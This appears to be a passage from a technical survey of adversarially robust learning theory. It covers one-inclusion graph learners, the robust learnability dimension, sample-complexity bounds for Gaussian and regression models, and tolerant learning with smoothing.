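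A robust error on a held-out example is thus possible only if the example counts towards the adversarial out-degree of v. By the leave-one-out argument,

expected robust risk after n - 1 examples ≤ (largest adversarial out-degree) / n.

Thresholds are an example with an infinite graph. Suppose the adversary can move inputs by up to ρ, and every edge points to the dataset with the negative label. An edge can then point away from a dataset only for a positive example, and that example must be the smallest positive one. Otherwise, a smaller positive example would remain after its removal, and any negative example would have to lie more than 2ρ below the remaining one, too far away to share a perturbation with the removed example. So the adversarial out-degree is at most 1. With this orientation, the five steps give the threshold learner from the first section, with the same bound of 1/n.

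### A graph with three points

Let X consist of three points a, z and b, and let H have two predictors. One labels a, z, b as +, +, -, and the other labels them as +, -, -. The adversary can turn a or b into z, so U(a) = {a, z} and U(b) = {b, z}. As in the construction where local learners fail, let U(z) = {a, z, b}, so that no robustly realizable dataset contains z.

For n = 1, the graph has two vertices, {(a, +1)} and {(b, -1)}. The first predictor is robustly correct on a, and the second on b. The two examples have opposite labels and share the perturbation z, so an edge connects the vertices. The edge must point away from one of them, so the largest adversarial out-degree is 1 and the bound is 1/1 = 1. Without training data, the learner must choose a fixed label for z, and if the distribution contains only the example with the opposite label, the learner's robust risk is 1.

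For n = 2, the dataset {(a, +1), (b, -1)} is not robustly realizable, because z would need both labels. The only vertices are {(a, +1), (a, +1)} and {(b, -1), (b, -1)}. They share no example, so no edge connects them. The adversarial out-degree is 0, so the robust risk after one training example is 0. If that example is (b, -1) and the adversary shows the learner z, P+ is empty and the learner correctly answers -1.

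A second triple of points a', z', b' makes the graph more interesting. Let H contain all four ways of labelling z and z', with a and a' always positive and b and b' always negative. For n = 2, datasets that repeat an example still have no edges. The other four datasets form a square, written here without the labels:

{a, a'}, {a, b'}, {b, b'}, {b, a'}, and back to {a, a'}.

Pointing the edges around the square gives each dataset an adversarial out-degree of 1, so the expected robust risk after one example is at most 1/2. The true worst case is lower. A robustly realizable distribution contains at most one example from each triple, with probabilities p and 1 - p. The learner errs only if it trains on a particular one of these two examples and is tested on the other, which happens with probability p(1 - p), or at most 1/4.

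In the construction used against local learners, no two examples with opposite labels share a perturbation, so the global graph has no edges and its learner needs no training data.

### Any learner can orient the graph

Montasser and colleagues prove a converse to show that the best orientation gives a nearly optimal learner. They turn any learner A into an orientation whose adversarial out-degree is small if A has low risk.

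The proof averages over many training sets drawn from a dataset twice as large, because a low expected risk does not guarantee that A makes few errors after training on one particular set. If each edge named z instead pointed at the dataset whose label agrees with A's answer at z after training on the shared examples, the adversarial out-degree of a dataset would be the number of A's leave-one-out errors on it. That number could be large despite the low expected risk, since random sampling may almost never produce those training sets.

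Consider the graph for datasets of size 2n. For each dataset v, let A train on n random draws from v, with replacement. For each example t in v, define

p_t(v) = the probability that A makes a robust error on example t, given that t is not among the n draws.

If p_t(v) is below 1/2, all edges for example t point towards v. An edge can point in either direction if neither endpoint meets this condition.

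This rule never gives an edge two opposite directions. Take an edge named z between v and u, which differ in one example. When the draws do not include that example, training sets from v and from u have the same distribution. After each such training set, A gives z one label, which is wrong for either v or u. The two error probabilities at z therefore sum to 1, so the values of p_t for v and u cannot both be below 1/2.

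It remains to bound the adversarial out-degree. An edge for example t can point away from v only if p_t(v) ≥ 1/2, so

adversarial out-degree of v ≤ 2 × (p_1(v) + ... + p_2n(v)).

(Examples that appear twice in v have no edges, since the remaining copy fixes the label of every perturbation. We can leave them out of the sum.) The n draws miss an example that appears once with probability

(1 - 1/(2n))^n ≥ 1/2.

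Conditioning on this event can therefore at most double a probability, and p_t(v) is at most twice the overall probability that A makes a robust error on example t. Summed over all 2n examples, these overall probabilities equal 2n times A's expected robust risk on the uniform distribution over v. That distribution is robustly realizable because v is, so A's risk on it is at most E_n(A; H, U). Putting the factors together,

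adversarial out-degree of v ≤ 2 × 2 × 2n × E_n(A; H, U) = 8n × E_n(A; H, U).

### The factor-four theorem

Let G be the learner that uses an orientation with the smallest possible maximum adversarial out-degree. Its orientation is at least as good as the one made from A. Dividing by the dataset size 2n gives the theorem: for every H, every U, every n and every learner A,

E_(2n-1)(G; H, U) ≤ 4 × E_n(A; H, U).

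With 2n - 1 examples, the graph learner G has a worst-case risk at most four times that of any learner A with n examples. A may be improper and may know H and U completely, so G is optimal for every pair (H, U), up to constants. The theorem also covers classes of infinite VC dimension. If no learner can succeed on a pair, G fails too.

The constants are moderate. If the best possible risk for some pair were 10/n, the best learner would need 1,000 examples to guarantee a risk of 1%. The graph learner's risk with 2n - 1 examples would be at most 40/n, so 7,999 examples would be enough.

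The risk depends on how well the graph can be oriented. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that an adversarial out-degree of order d is always possible, and Montasser confirmed this in August 2026.

### An orientation that exists but is hard to find

A best orientation always exists, because the adversarial out-degree is a whole number between 0 and n. If the inputs are real numbers or images with continuous pixel values, there are infinitely many datasets, and Montasser and colleagues bound the out-degree using Rado's selection principle, from 1949. It implies that if every finite part of the graph has an orientation with adversarial out-degree at most k, then so does the whole graph. The principle does not construct this orientation, and the proof gives no practical way to find a best one.

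Finite graphs can also be far too large. With 1,000 possible inputs and n = 10, there are about 3 × 10^26 collections of ten labelled examples, and the learner would have to check which of them are robustly realizable. The classical graph is much smaller because it involves only the given inputs. With intervals and 100 inputs, it has 5,051 vertices.

Unlike a local learner, the graph learner must also be given U everywhere. It is therefore more useful as a benchmark for other learners than as a program to run.

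### Expected risk and unlucky training sets

The factor-four theorem bounds only the expected risk. Using Markov's inequality to turn this into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ introduces a factor of 1/δ. For the classical algorithm, Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the risk always matches the optimal rate of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) refuted this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*. They gave counterexamples for most classes of practical interest, including intervals and halfspaces in two or more dimensions. For these classes, some orientation with out-degree of order d has an error of order d/(nδ) with probability at least δ, over a wide range of δ, so Markov's inequality gives essentially the best available bound.

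We want to concentrate the learner's errors on a few training sets. We use the earlier class, in which each predictor answers +1 at at most one point. The inputs are uniform on 1 to 2n, and every label is negative. For each set of n + 1 inputs, one edge may point away from the all-negative labelling, so the learner may be wrong for one choice of the held-out input. We want to choose these edges so that, after certain bad training sets, the learner is wrong on every unseen input.

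This is possible as long as no two bad training sets can be extended to the same set of n + 1 inputs. One way to ensure this is to group all training sets of n distinct numbers by the remainder of their sum when divided by 2n + 1. If two different training sets can be extended to the same set of n + 1 inputs, they differ in exactly one number, so their sums differ by between 1 and 2n - 1 and they belong to different groups. Any one group can therefore serve as the bad training sets. The largest of the 2n + 1 groups contains at least a fraction 1/(2n + 1) of all training sets.

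With n = 2, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3} both have sum 5. Adding one unseen input to {1, 4} gives {1, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 4}, and adding one to {2, 3} gives {1, 2, 3} or {2, 3, 4}. These four sets are all different, so the orientation can make the learner wrong on both unseen inputs after it sees either pair.

With n = 100, the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/201. This holds even with repeated draws, because they only shrink the set of seen inputs and the same grouping works for every size. The optimal rate at this confidence level is about 6%, ignoring constants. The learner does worse because of how the edges were oriented. Pointing every edge at the all-negative labelling gives the same maximum out-degree and a learner that makes no errors on this distribution.

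The global graph has the same weakness. When U(x) = {x}, the bad orientation is one of those that minimise the largest adversarial out-degree, so the definition of G allows it.

One remedy, which Haussler and colleagues used, is to split the data into about log(1/δ) parts, train on each part and select the best predictor. This gives an error of order d log(1/δ)/n, where log(1/δ) multiplies d instead of being added to it. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, found a better one. They train the same learner on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n - 1 and take a majority vote. If the learner is symmetric and makes at most k leave-one-out errors on any realizable dataset, with probability at least 1 - δ the vote has a risk of at most

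9.64 × (k + ln(2/δ)) / n.

With k = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, this is about 8.3%, whereas Markov's inequality gives no useful bound. The short initial segments are left out because their errors would add up to a logarithmic factor.

The underlying theorem bounds the average risk of these predictors for any loss between 0 and 1, and Hanneke and Shaeiri observe that its proof applies unchanged to robust loss. A vote can make a robust error only if at least half of the voters are wrong at the same perturbation, so its robust risk is at most twice the voters' average robust risk. The same vote over graph learners therefore replaces the factor 1/δ with an added term of order log(1/δ)/n.

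## The dimension that decides what is robustly learnable (2022)

The factor-four theorem shows that the graph learner is nearly as good as any other, but not how many examples a given pair (H, U) requires or whether any number is enough. In ordinary learning, the VC dimension d determines both. In robust learning, a finite d is sufficient for learnability, but Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that it is not necessary.

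### Two easy problems with infinite VC dimension

The adversary with U(x) = X can replace any input with any other. If H contains every predictor on an infinite set X, d is infinite, yet one training example is enough in the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the learner only has to find the more common label, because any non-constant predictor has robust risk 1. This takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

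The second problem is closer to practice. H contains all halfspaces through the origin over infinitely many features, and the adversary may change every feature except the first k. Again d is infinite, but on the order of k examples suffice. A halfspace that gives nonzero weight to any feature after the first k has robust risk 1, because the adversary can push any input across the boundary by changing that feature. The other halfspaces depend only on the first k features, so their robust errors are ordinary errors, and they form a class of VC dimension k. With k = 5 and ε = δ = 0.01, the optimal rate for ordinary learning gives about 960 examples, ignoring constants.

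Robust ERM also learns both pairs, because v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class, is 1 in the first problem and at most k + 1 in the second. But v does not determine what is robustly learnable either, because it is infinite for the 2019 class that no proper learner can robustly learn, even though an improper learner can learn that class without any data.

### The definition

In 2022 Montasser and colleagues found a quantity that does give the answer, using the global one-inclusion graph. Write Γ_n for this graph on datasets of size n. The dimension of the pair, dim(H, U), is the largest n for which some finite part of Γ_n is hard to orient, in the sense that every orientation leaves a dataset with adversarial out-degree at least n/3. In symbols,

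dim(H, U) = max { n : for some finite part F of Γ_n, every orientation O of F has a dataset v in F with outdeg(v; O) ≥ n/3 },

where outdeg(v; O) is the adversarial out-degree of v. The dimension is infinite if arbitrarily large n qualify, and 0 if none does.

In the first problem above, Γ_1 has an edge between every positive example and every negative one. Each edge points away from one of its ends, so that dataset has an out-degree of 1. For n ≥ 2 there are no edges, because a robustly realizable dataset contains only one label and two such datasets with different labels have no example in common. So the dimension is 1.

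In the second problem, two examples share a perturbation only if their first k features agree. The edges can therefore follow an orientation of the classical graph for halfspaces in k dimensions, with out-degree at most k. When n exceeds 3k, k is less than n/3, so the dimension is at most 3k. The dimension is also at least k. Some k inputs can receive all 2^k labellings robustly, and the resulting datasets form a cube in which each dataset has k edges. Each edge adds to the out-degree of only one dataset, so the average out-degree is k/2 under any orientation. Some dataset therefore has out-degree at least k/2, which exceeds k/3. The same argument shows that when U(x) = {x}, the dimension lies between d and 3d.

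### What the dimension determines

H is robustly learnable with respect to U exactly when dim(H, U) is finite. If n is larger than the dimension, every finite subgraph of Γ_n has an orientation with all out-degrees below n/3. Rado's selection principle extends the orientation to the whole graph, and the leave-one-out argument then gives a learner whose expected robust risk after n - 1 examples is at most 1/3.

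The other direction uses the earlier result that any learner with m examples yields an orientation of Γ_2m whose out-degrees are at most 8m times the learner's worst-case risk. If n = 2m satisfies the definition's condition, some dataset has an out-degree of at least 2m/3, so the worst-case risk is at least 1/12. If the dimension is infinite, this bound holds at arbitrarily large sample sizes, so no amount of data can guarantee a risk below 1/12.

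The dimension also gives the sample complexity in the realizable setting, up to a squared logarithm. Writing D for dim(H, U) in the next three formulas only, every learner needs at least on the order of D/ε examples, and

(D log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

are enough, up to a constant. The lower bound uses the device from ordinary learning of giving one example most of the probability. The upper bound comes from boosting the graph learner and applying sample compression to the resulting vote, two steps that cost a logarithm each. Boosting is necessary in this proof because the definition compares the out-degree with n/3. It does not guarantee that the out-degree stays near D as n grows, which would have given a risk of order D/n directly.

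In the agnostic setting, the reduction described earlier gives an upper bound of order

(D log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Montasser and colleagues describe the agnostic upper bound as tight up to logarithmic factors, but their lower bound is the realizable one, of order D/ε. Up to those factors, both bounds scale the same way with D, and the upper bound is larger by a factor of 1/ε. With D = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and the δ term, the realizable lower and upper bounds are 1,000 and about 48,000 examples, while the agnostic upper bound is about 4.8 million.

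It was not obvious that any such dimension would exist. In 2019 Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues had constructed a learning problem that no dimension resembling the VC dimension can characterise. They counted a dimension as resembling the VC dimension if a finite set of points and predictors is enough to show that it is at least n, as n points and 2^n predictors are for the VC dimension. The new dimension meets this requirement because its definition refers to a finite part of the graph. However, U(x) may be infinite, so evaluating predictors at finitely many points is not enough, and one must be able to check directly whether a predictor is constant on U(x).

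### Shattering whole perturbation sets

A definition that involves every orientation of a graph is awkward to use, and Montasser and colleagues had considered two simpler candidates in 2019. The first is the largest number of inputs x_1, ..., x_m for which H can realize every possible labeling while giving all points in each input's perturbation set the same label. For halfspaces and Euclidean balls, this is the fat-shattering dimension, which measures how many points a class can shatter with a margin.

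This number gives a lower bound on the sample complexity, but it can be 0 for a class that no learner can learn. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs of closed balls, with different pairs far apart, where the balls in the i-th pair have centres a_i and b_i and touch only at z_i. Away from z_i, every predictor in H outputs +1 on the ball around a_i and -1 on the ball around b_i, and H contains every labelling of the touching points. No ball can be labelled entirely +1 by one predictor in H and entirely -1 by another, so H does not shatter even one perturbation set.

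The lower bound uses 2n pairs. A coin flip chooses one centre from each pair, and the distribution is uniform on the chosen centres with their usual labels. Some predictor in H is robustly correct on all of them. After n examples, at least half of the pairs are unseen, and for each of these the learner labels z_i wrongly with probability 1/2. Its expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/4 for every n, even though it knows U completely. Knowing U was enough in the construction against local learners because the adversary could reach each middle point from only one side. Here the adversary can reach it from both, so the learner needs the data to tell which side occurs.

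The labels add no information in this example, since the position of a centre determines its label. If we keep only d of the pairs, a learner needs on the order of d/ε examples, but none of them has to be labelled. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022) shows more generally that, when unlabelled examples are also available, the failed candidate dimension determines how many labelled examples a learner needs in the realizable setting. Ashtiani and colleagues note that this holds in the agnostic setting only if the learner is allowed a robust risk about three times the best possible.

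### The robust shattering dimension

The second candidate allows the two labels of a point to come from different originals. H robustly shatters z_1, ..., z_m if each z_i is a perturbation of two inputs a_i and b_i (which may coincide), and for every choice of labels y_1, ..., y_m some predictor in H does the following for all i:

- if y_i = +1, it outputs +1 on all of U(a_i)
- if y_i = -1, it outputs -1 on all of U(b_i)

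The robust shattering dimension is the largest such m. It is at least as large as the first candidate, because we may take a_i = b_i, and at most d, because the predictors also shatter the points z_i in the ordinary sense. It is infinite for the touching balls, as it should be.

The 2019 paper proves lower bounds of order (r + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (r + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one, where r is the robust shattering dimension. The second bound shows that the 1/ε² factor in the agnostic upper bound is necessary whenever r is comparable to dim(H, U). The paper leaves open whether a finite r is enough for learning.

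### Cubes and rings

Multiclass learning, which has more than two labels, gives a reason to doubt it. The older candidate there was the Natarajan dimension, the largest n for which we can pick n points and two labels for each so that all 2^n combinations occur. These labellings form a cube. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension has a weaker condition, requiring only a finite set of labellings of n points in which, for every labelling and every point, another labelling in the set differs at that point only. Brukhim and colleagues call such a set a pseudo-cube. In 2022 they proved that the DS dimension characterises multiclass learnability and that the Natarajan dimension does not.

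A small example shows the difference. With two points and the labels 1 to 4, let a class produce the eight labellings

(1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,4), (4,4), (4,1).

Each labelling differs from the next at one point, and the last differs from the first at one point, so they form a ring. For each of the two points, every labelling has a neighbour that differs from it only there, so the DS dimension is 2. A Natarajan dimension of 2 would require a cube, which needs two first labels that both occur with the same two second labels. No such pair exists, so the Natarajan dimension is only 1.

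The same ring can occur in the global graph. Let p_1, ..., p_4 be inputs with labels alternating between +1 and -1, arranged in a circle so that each shares a perturbation with its two neighbours, and define q_1, ..., q_4 in the same way. For each pair (i, j) in the list above, let H contain a predictor that is robustly correct on p_i and q_j but on no other p or q. Choose the perturbation sets of the remaining points so that no predictor is robustly correct on them. Then the eight datasets {p_i, q_j} form a ring in Γ_2, but H robustly shatters only one point.

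Montasser and colleagues therefore proposed a third candidate, the full-degree dimension. It is the largest n for which Γ_n has a finite part where every dataset has an edge for each of its n examples. In the ring it is 2. When U(x) = {x} it equals d, because a set of labellings that allows any single label to be flipped must contain all 2^n labellings. It is also easier to verify than dim(H, U), since verifying it requires only listing neighbours, without considering orientations.

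The online version of the problem has an even simpler answer. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) considers a game in which the adversary shows the learner a perturbed input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals the original and the true label. In the realizable setting, the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee equals the greatest depth of a tree in which each node holds two originals that share a perturbation, one for each label. For every path through the tree, some predictor in H must be robustly correct on the originals along it. The next pair may depend on which originals were revealed earlier. In the ring, the adversary can start with p_1 and p_2, then continue with q_1 and q_2 after p_1, or with q_2 and q_3 after p_2. This forces two mistakes, although H robustly shatters only one point.

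### The three conjectures

The 2022 paper ends its discussion of the dimension with three conjectures:

1. For fixed ε and δ, the sample complexity is of the same order as the full-degree dimension.
2. The robust shattering dimension does not characterise learnability, because it can stay bounded while dim(H, U) is arbitrarily large.
3. dim(H, U) is at most of order d for every H and U.

Montasser proved the third in August 2026. Until then, the best general bound was of order d d* up to logarithms, from the 2019 learner, or of order v where v was smaller. The proof shows that a vote over robust ERMs makes at most Cd leave-one-out errors on any robustly realizable dataset, for some constant C. If every edge points to the dataset whose label agrees with this learner's prediction, no out-degree exceeds Cd, so the dimension is at most 3Cd.

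The first conjecture is still open. Hanneke and Shaeiri list it as future work in September 2026, because their bounds cover the worst U and a particular pair may need far less data. Part of the difficulty is that the counting argument for cubes fails in general. In a cube, each example has one edge, but in the global graph it may have many, and those edges together count only once towards the out-degree. If one dataset has edges to 99 others for the same perturbation and all of them point away from it, only one of the hundred datasets has an outgoing edge. So even if every dataset has full degree, it does not immediately follow that some dataset has a large out-degree.

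No published result appears to settle the second conjecture. In the ring example, the robust shattering dimension is only 1 and the full-degree dimension is 2, but a proof would need examples in which dim(H, U) grows without limit. The proof of the third conjecture shows that the VC dimension of these examples would have to grow at least in proportion to dim(H, U), which narrows the search.

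## Whether robustness costs extra data: easier goals and specific data models (2018 to 2025)

Until August 2026, nobody knew whether robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning in the worst case over all distributions. By 2018, researchers had shown that it does for some kinds of data. Others relaxed the goal slightly and obtained bounds close to those of ordinary learning.

### Two Gaussian clusters

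In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues described a simple data model in which robustness is expensive. It has p features and an unknown centre θ, a list of p numbers with Euclidean length √p, so a typical entry is about 1. The label y is a fair coin flip, and the input is

x = yθ + noise,

where the noise in each feature is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ = c p^(1/4), for a small constant c. When p is large, the noise in any single feature swamps the signal, so a learner has to combine many features.

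One example is enough for ordinary learning. The classifier labels a new input x with the sign of w·x, where w = y_1 x_1. The signal contributes p to w·x, with the sign of the correct label. The main disturbance, the product of the two noise terms, has size about σ² in each feature but a random sign, so over p features it adds up to only about σ²√p = c²p. If c is small enough, the error rate is at most 1%.

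An adversary who can move each feature by up to ρ can change w·x by ρ(|w_1| + ... + |w_p|). The noise in w no longer cancels, because the adversary chooses the direction of each change based on the sign of the corresponding weight. The weights have size about σ, so the total change is about ρσp. This exceeds the signal once ρ is greater than about 1/σ, which is of order p^(-1/4).

More data helps because averaging y_i x_i over n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The adversary's change is then about ρσp/√n, which falls below p when n exceeds ρ²σ² = c²ρ²√p. Schmidt and colleagues proved that order ρ²√p examples are enough for a robust risk of 1% when ρ is between p^(-1/4)/4 and 1/4.

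Their lower bound holds for every learner, whatever predictor it outputs. Suppose the entries of θ are independent standard Gaussians. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector m whose entries have typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). Given these examples, new positive examples follow a Gaussian centred at m, and new negative ones follow a Gaussian of the same shape centred at -m. If no entry of m exceeds ρ in size, the adversary can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any predictor's error rates on the two classes add up to 1, and its robust risk is at least 1/2 on average.

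The largest of p Gaussian entries is about √(2 log p) times the typical size, which is where the proof loses a logarithm. The conclusion is that with fewer than order

ρ²√p / log p

examples, every learner has an expected robust risk of almost 1/2. With p = 100 million, σ = 50 and ρ = 0.5, one example gives an ordinary error rate of about 0.003%. After 15 examples, the expected robust risk is still at least 49% for every learner, although a predictor that knew θ would make almost no robust errors.

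### A gap that rounding removes

The size of the gap depends on the data model. Schmidt and colleagues also considered inputs whose features are all +1 or -1. Each feature matches a hidden pattern (reversed for negative examples) with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order p^(-1/4). One example is again enough for ordinary learning. A learner that outputs a linear predictor needs at least order √p/log p examples to withstand changes of order τ, and no linear predictor withstands changes much larger than τ.

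A predictor that first rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and -1 undoes any change smaller than 1. After rounding, the problem is the same as learning without an adversary, and a single example is enough. In this model, robustness therefore requires extra data only when the predictor must be linear. Pixels in MNIST images are nearly black or white, and networks with a built-in thresholding layer needed significantly fewer MNIST images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

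### The minimax rate for Gaussian classification

The Gaussian result compares the data needed to reach one fixed level of risk. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, 2020) asked how fast a learner can approach the best possible robust risk. They allowed any two Gaussian clusters with opposite centres μ and -μ and a shared covariance that the learner does not know. The adversary may add any vector from a closed convex set that is symmetric about the origin.

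Suppose for simplicity that every feature has independent noise with standard deviation 1. Let z be the allowed perturbation closest to μ, and let a be the length of μ - z. The most damaging attack moves the two clusters towards each other by subtracting z from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones, which leaves the clusters centred at μ - z and z - μ. The best possible robust risk is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds a, and the halfspace with weights μ - z achieves it.

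How much an attack hurts depends on the direction of μ as well as its length. Suppose μ has length 6 and the adversary can change each feature by up to 6/√p. If all entries of μ are equal, each is 6/√p, so the adversary can erase the difference between the clusters, and no predictor does better than guessing. If μ has only one nonzero entry, the problem is equally easy without an adversary, but now a is 6 - 6/√p, and the best robust risk falls towards one in a billion as p grows.

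The minimax excess risk, meaning the gap to the best robust risk, is of order

e^(-a²/2) × p/n,

up to factors that are small compared with the exponential. A plug-in learner reaches this rate. It estimates μ by the average of y_i x_i, finds the allowed perturbation closest to that estimate, and uses the difference as the weights of a halfspace, after correcting for the estimated noise pattern. The simple average from 2018 does not reach it, because with unlimited data it converges to the best ordinary predictor, which is generally not the best robust one.

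For the lower bound, Dan and colleagues restricted the adversary to the single shift z. Robust learning is then at least as hard as ordinary learning of two clusters with centres at distance a from the origin, for which the rate was already known. So robust learning needs about as much data as ordinary learning at the separation a that remains after the attack.

Robust learning needs more data here only because the separation is smaller. If the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ, then a is the length of μ minus ρ. With μ of length 4 and ρ = 1, the best achievable risk rises from about 0.003% to 0.13%. The excess risk at a given n also grows by a factor of about e^3.5 = 33, so the learner needs about 33 times as many examples to come equally close to its optimum. This factor is bounded by a constant when ρ is at most on the order of 1 over the length of μ, but it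 can be exponential in p for strong attacks on widely separated clusters.

### Regression under attack

In regression, the learner predicts a number instead of a label. The data follow y = f(x) + noise for an unknown function f, and the adversary shifts x before the learner applies its estimate of f. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, measured the error as the largest difference between f(x) and the estimate at x + s, over all inputs x and allowed shifts s.

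Even a learner that knows f exactly cannot avoid some error. When it sees an input z, the original could have been any input that the adversary can turn into z, and f may take different values on those inputs. The best answer is the midpoint between the largest and smallest of these values, and the unavoidable error is half their difference. The maximum of this error over all z is called the floor, L*(f). If f is a step that jumps from 0 to 1, the floor is 1/2 for any adversary, however weak, who can push inputs across the jump from either side.

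The optimal estimator imitates this rule. It first computes a good ordinary estimate of f, then replaces its value at each z with the midpoint between its largest and smallest values over the possible originals. If the first estimate has an expected maximum error of R, the result has an error under attack of at most

R + L*(f).

No estimator's error under attack can be lower than L*(f) or its own error without an attack. The minimax rate is therefore the ordinary rate plus the largest value of L*(f) over functions f in the class.

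The floor does not shrink as n grows, but the learner's error never exceeds it by more than R. In this setting, robustness raises the achievable error but does not slow convergence to it. For functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1, the ordinary rate is of order (log n / n)^(1/3), and an adversary who moves inputs by up to ρ adds a floor of up to ρ. Ignoring constants, the ordinary term is about 0.19 with 1,000 examples and 0.024 with a million. An attack with ρ = 0.1 adds up to 0.1, which is less than the ordinary term at 1,000 examples but more than it at a million.

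*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) extended this to errors averaged over inputs and to perturbation sets that vary with x. The rate is again a sum of two terms, one for ordinary estimation and one for the attack. An attack below a critical size leaves the order of the error unchanged, and this critical size shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The optimal estimator fits a separate low-degree polynomial in each small region of the input space, and the size of the regions must be adjusted when the attack is strong. A second version chooses the region size from the data. It does not require the smoothness of f or the strength of the attack as inputs, and its rate is worse by at most a logarithmic factor.

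The same paper reports a similar result for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. In that setting, Xing and colleagues found in 2021 that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reaches the minimax rate under Euclidean attacks. The right penalty here depends on how far the adversary can move an input.

### Extra separation and tolerance

*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies linear classification when some halfspace separates the classes with a margin of at least ρ on each side. For some families of such distributions, learning a predictor that withstands perturbations of size ρ may take order p/ε examples, while learning one that is only accurate takes fewer. If the margin is slightly larger than ρ, there is a bound on the number of examples needed for robustness that does not depend on p.

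Tolerant learning applies the same idea to general classes. The learner faces a ball U(x) of radius ρ and its competitors in H face a larger ball V(x) of radius (1 + γ)ρ, for some γ > 0, so the goal is

R_U(f; D) ≤ (smallest R_V(h; D) over h in H) + ε.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023) introduced this definition for general metric spaces in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, which first circulated in 2022. They argue that competing at exactly one radius makes little sense because nobody knows the exact size of the perturbations that matter in practice.

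Their first learner follows a method that practitioners already used. It replaces each training input x with a random point from the larger ball V(x) and trains any ordinary learner on the result. It then smooths the trained predictor h by giving each test input z the majority label of h on a small ball of radius γρ around z, similar to randomised smoothing.

The proof compares volumes. Take any z within ρ of x. The small ball around z lies inside V(x) and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of it. If h is wrong on less than a third of that fraction of V(x), it is wrong on less than a third of every such small ball, so the smoothed predictor is right on all of U(x). But h must then have a very low ordinary error on the randomly perturbed data, and the number of examples grows to order

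(d + log(1/δ)) / ε × (1 + 1/γ)^p.

With γ = 0.1, the last factor is 121 for p = 2 and more than 10^104 for p = 100.

Without tolerance, this recipe can fail even for thresholds. Suppose the only inputs are -1, labeled negative, and 1, labeled positive, and the adversary can move each by any distance less than 1. Then only a threshold at exactly 0 is robust. The learner sees random points on either side of 0 and has no chance of placing its threshold exactly there.

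The second learner in the same paper needs far less data in high dimensions. It adapts the 2019 boosting learner, which had to be right at every perturbed training point and paid a factor of d* to keep its vote small. With tolerance, the vote may be wrong on a tiny fraction of each larger ball, because smoothing removes those errors. Boosting reduces the error exponentially with the number of rounds, so the number of rounds grows only with log n and p log(1 + 1/γ), and thinning is unnecessary. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs order

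(d p log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, or the same expression with ε² in the agnostic setting.

### One robust ERM, then smoothing

In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues reached nearly the same bound without boosting. Their "almost proper" learner runs robust ERM once, using the larger balls V(x), and smooths the result. In the tolerantly realizable case, where some predictor in H withstands the larger perturbations perfectly, it needs order

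(d (log d + p log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, again up to logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1 and p = 100, the term p log(1 + 1/γ) is about 240.

V(x) contains infinitely many points, so v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class, may be infinite. The proof avoids this problem by using a finite set of test points inside each V(x). Ordinary VC theory guarantees that about d/η test points can be chosen so that any predictor in H that gives a label on at least a fraction η of V(x) also gives that label at one of the test points. If the smoothed predictor is wrong somewhere in U(x), the unsmoothed one is wrong on at least half of a small ball, and therefore at one of the test points, provided that η is small enough. The robust risk after smoothing is thus no greater than the original predictor's robust risk against the test points.

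Against k perturbations per input, v is only of order d log k, by the counting argument in the section on early guarantees. Here log k is of order log d + p log(1 + 1/γ), which gives the bound. The learner doesn't need to find the test points, because they appear only in the proof. For the agnostic setting, a variant runs robust ERM on the points of a fine grid and gives every other input the label of its nearest grid point.

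Smoothing takes the output outside H, and some step of this kind is unavoidable. Ashtiani and colleagues adapted the 2019 impossibility proof so that tolerance could not help a proper learner at any radius. In their class, each predictor has its own prime number q. Near every input x_i on which it is vulnerable, it gives the wrong label at the points

x_i + ρ/q, x_i + ρ/q², x_i + ρ/q³, ...

and the right label elsewhere. These points come arbitrarily close to x_i, so even a much weaker adversary can reach one. Different primes never produce the same point near x_i, so no two predictors share a mistake, and the rest of the proof is as in 2019.

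Smoothing solves this problem because the wrong labels are on isolated points that take up no volume, so the majority label on every small ball is correct. The output is no longer in H, but it differs from a member of H only near that member's decision boundary.

In August 2026, Montasser improved the realizable bound to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The new bound does not depend on p or γ and requires no tolerance, but his learner takes a vote over many robust ERMs, while the 2025 learner needs only one.

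### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

A predictor makes a robust error on an example only if it mislabels the clean input x or its prediction changes somewhere in U(x). In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust risk along these lines and pointed out that unlabelled inputs are enough to measure how often the prediction changes.

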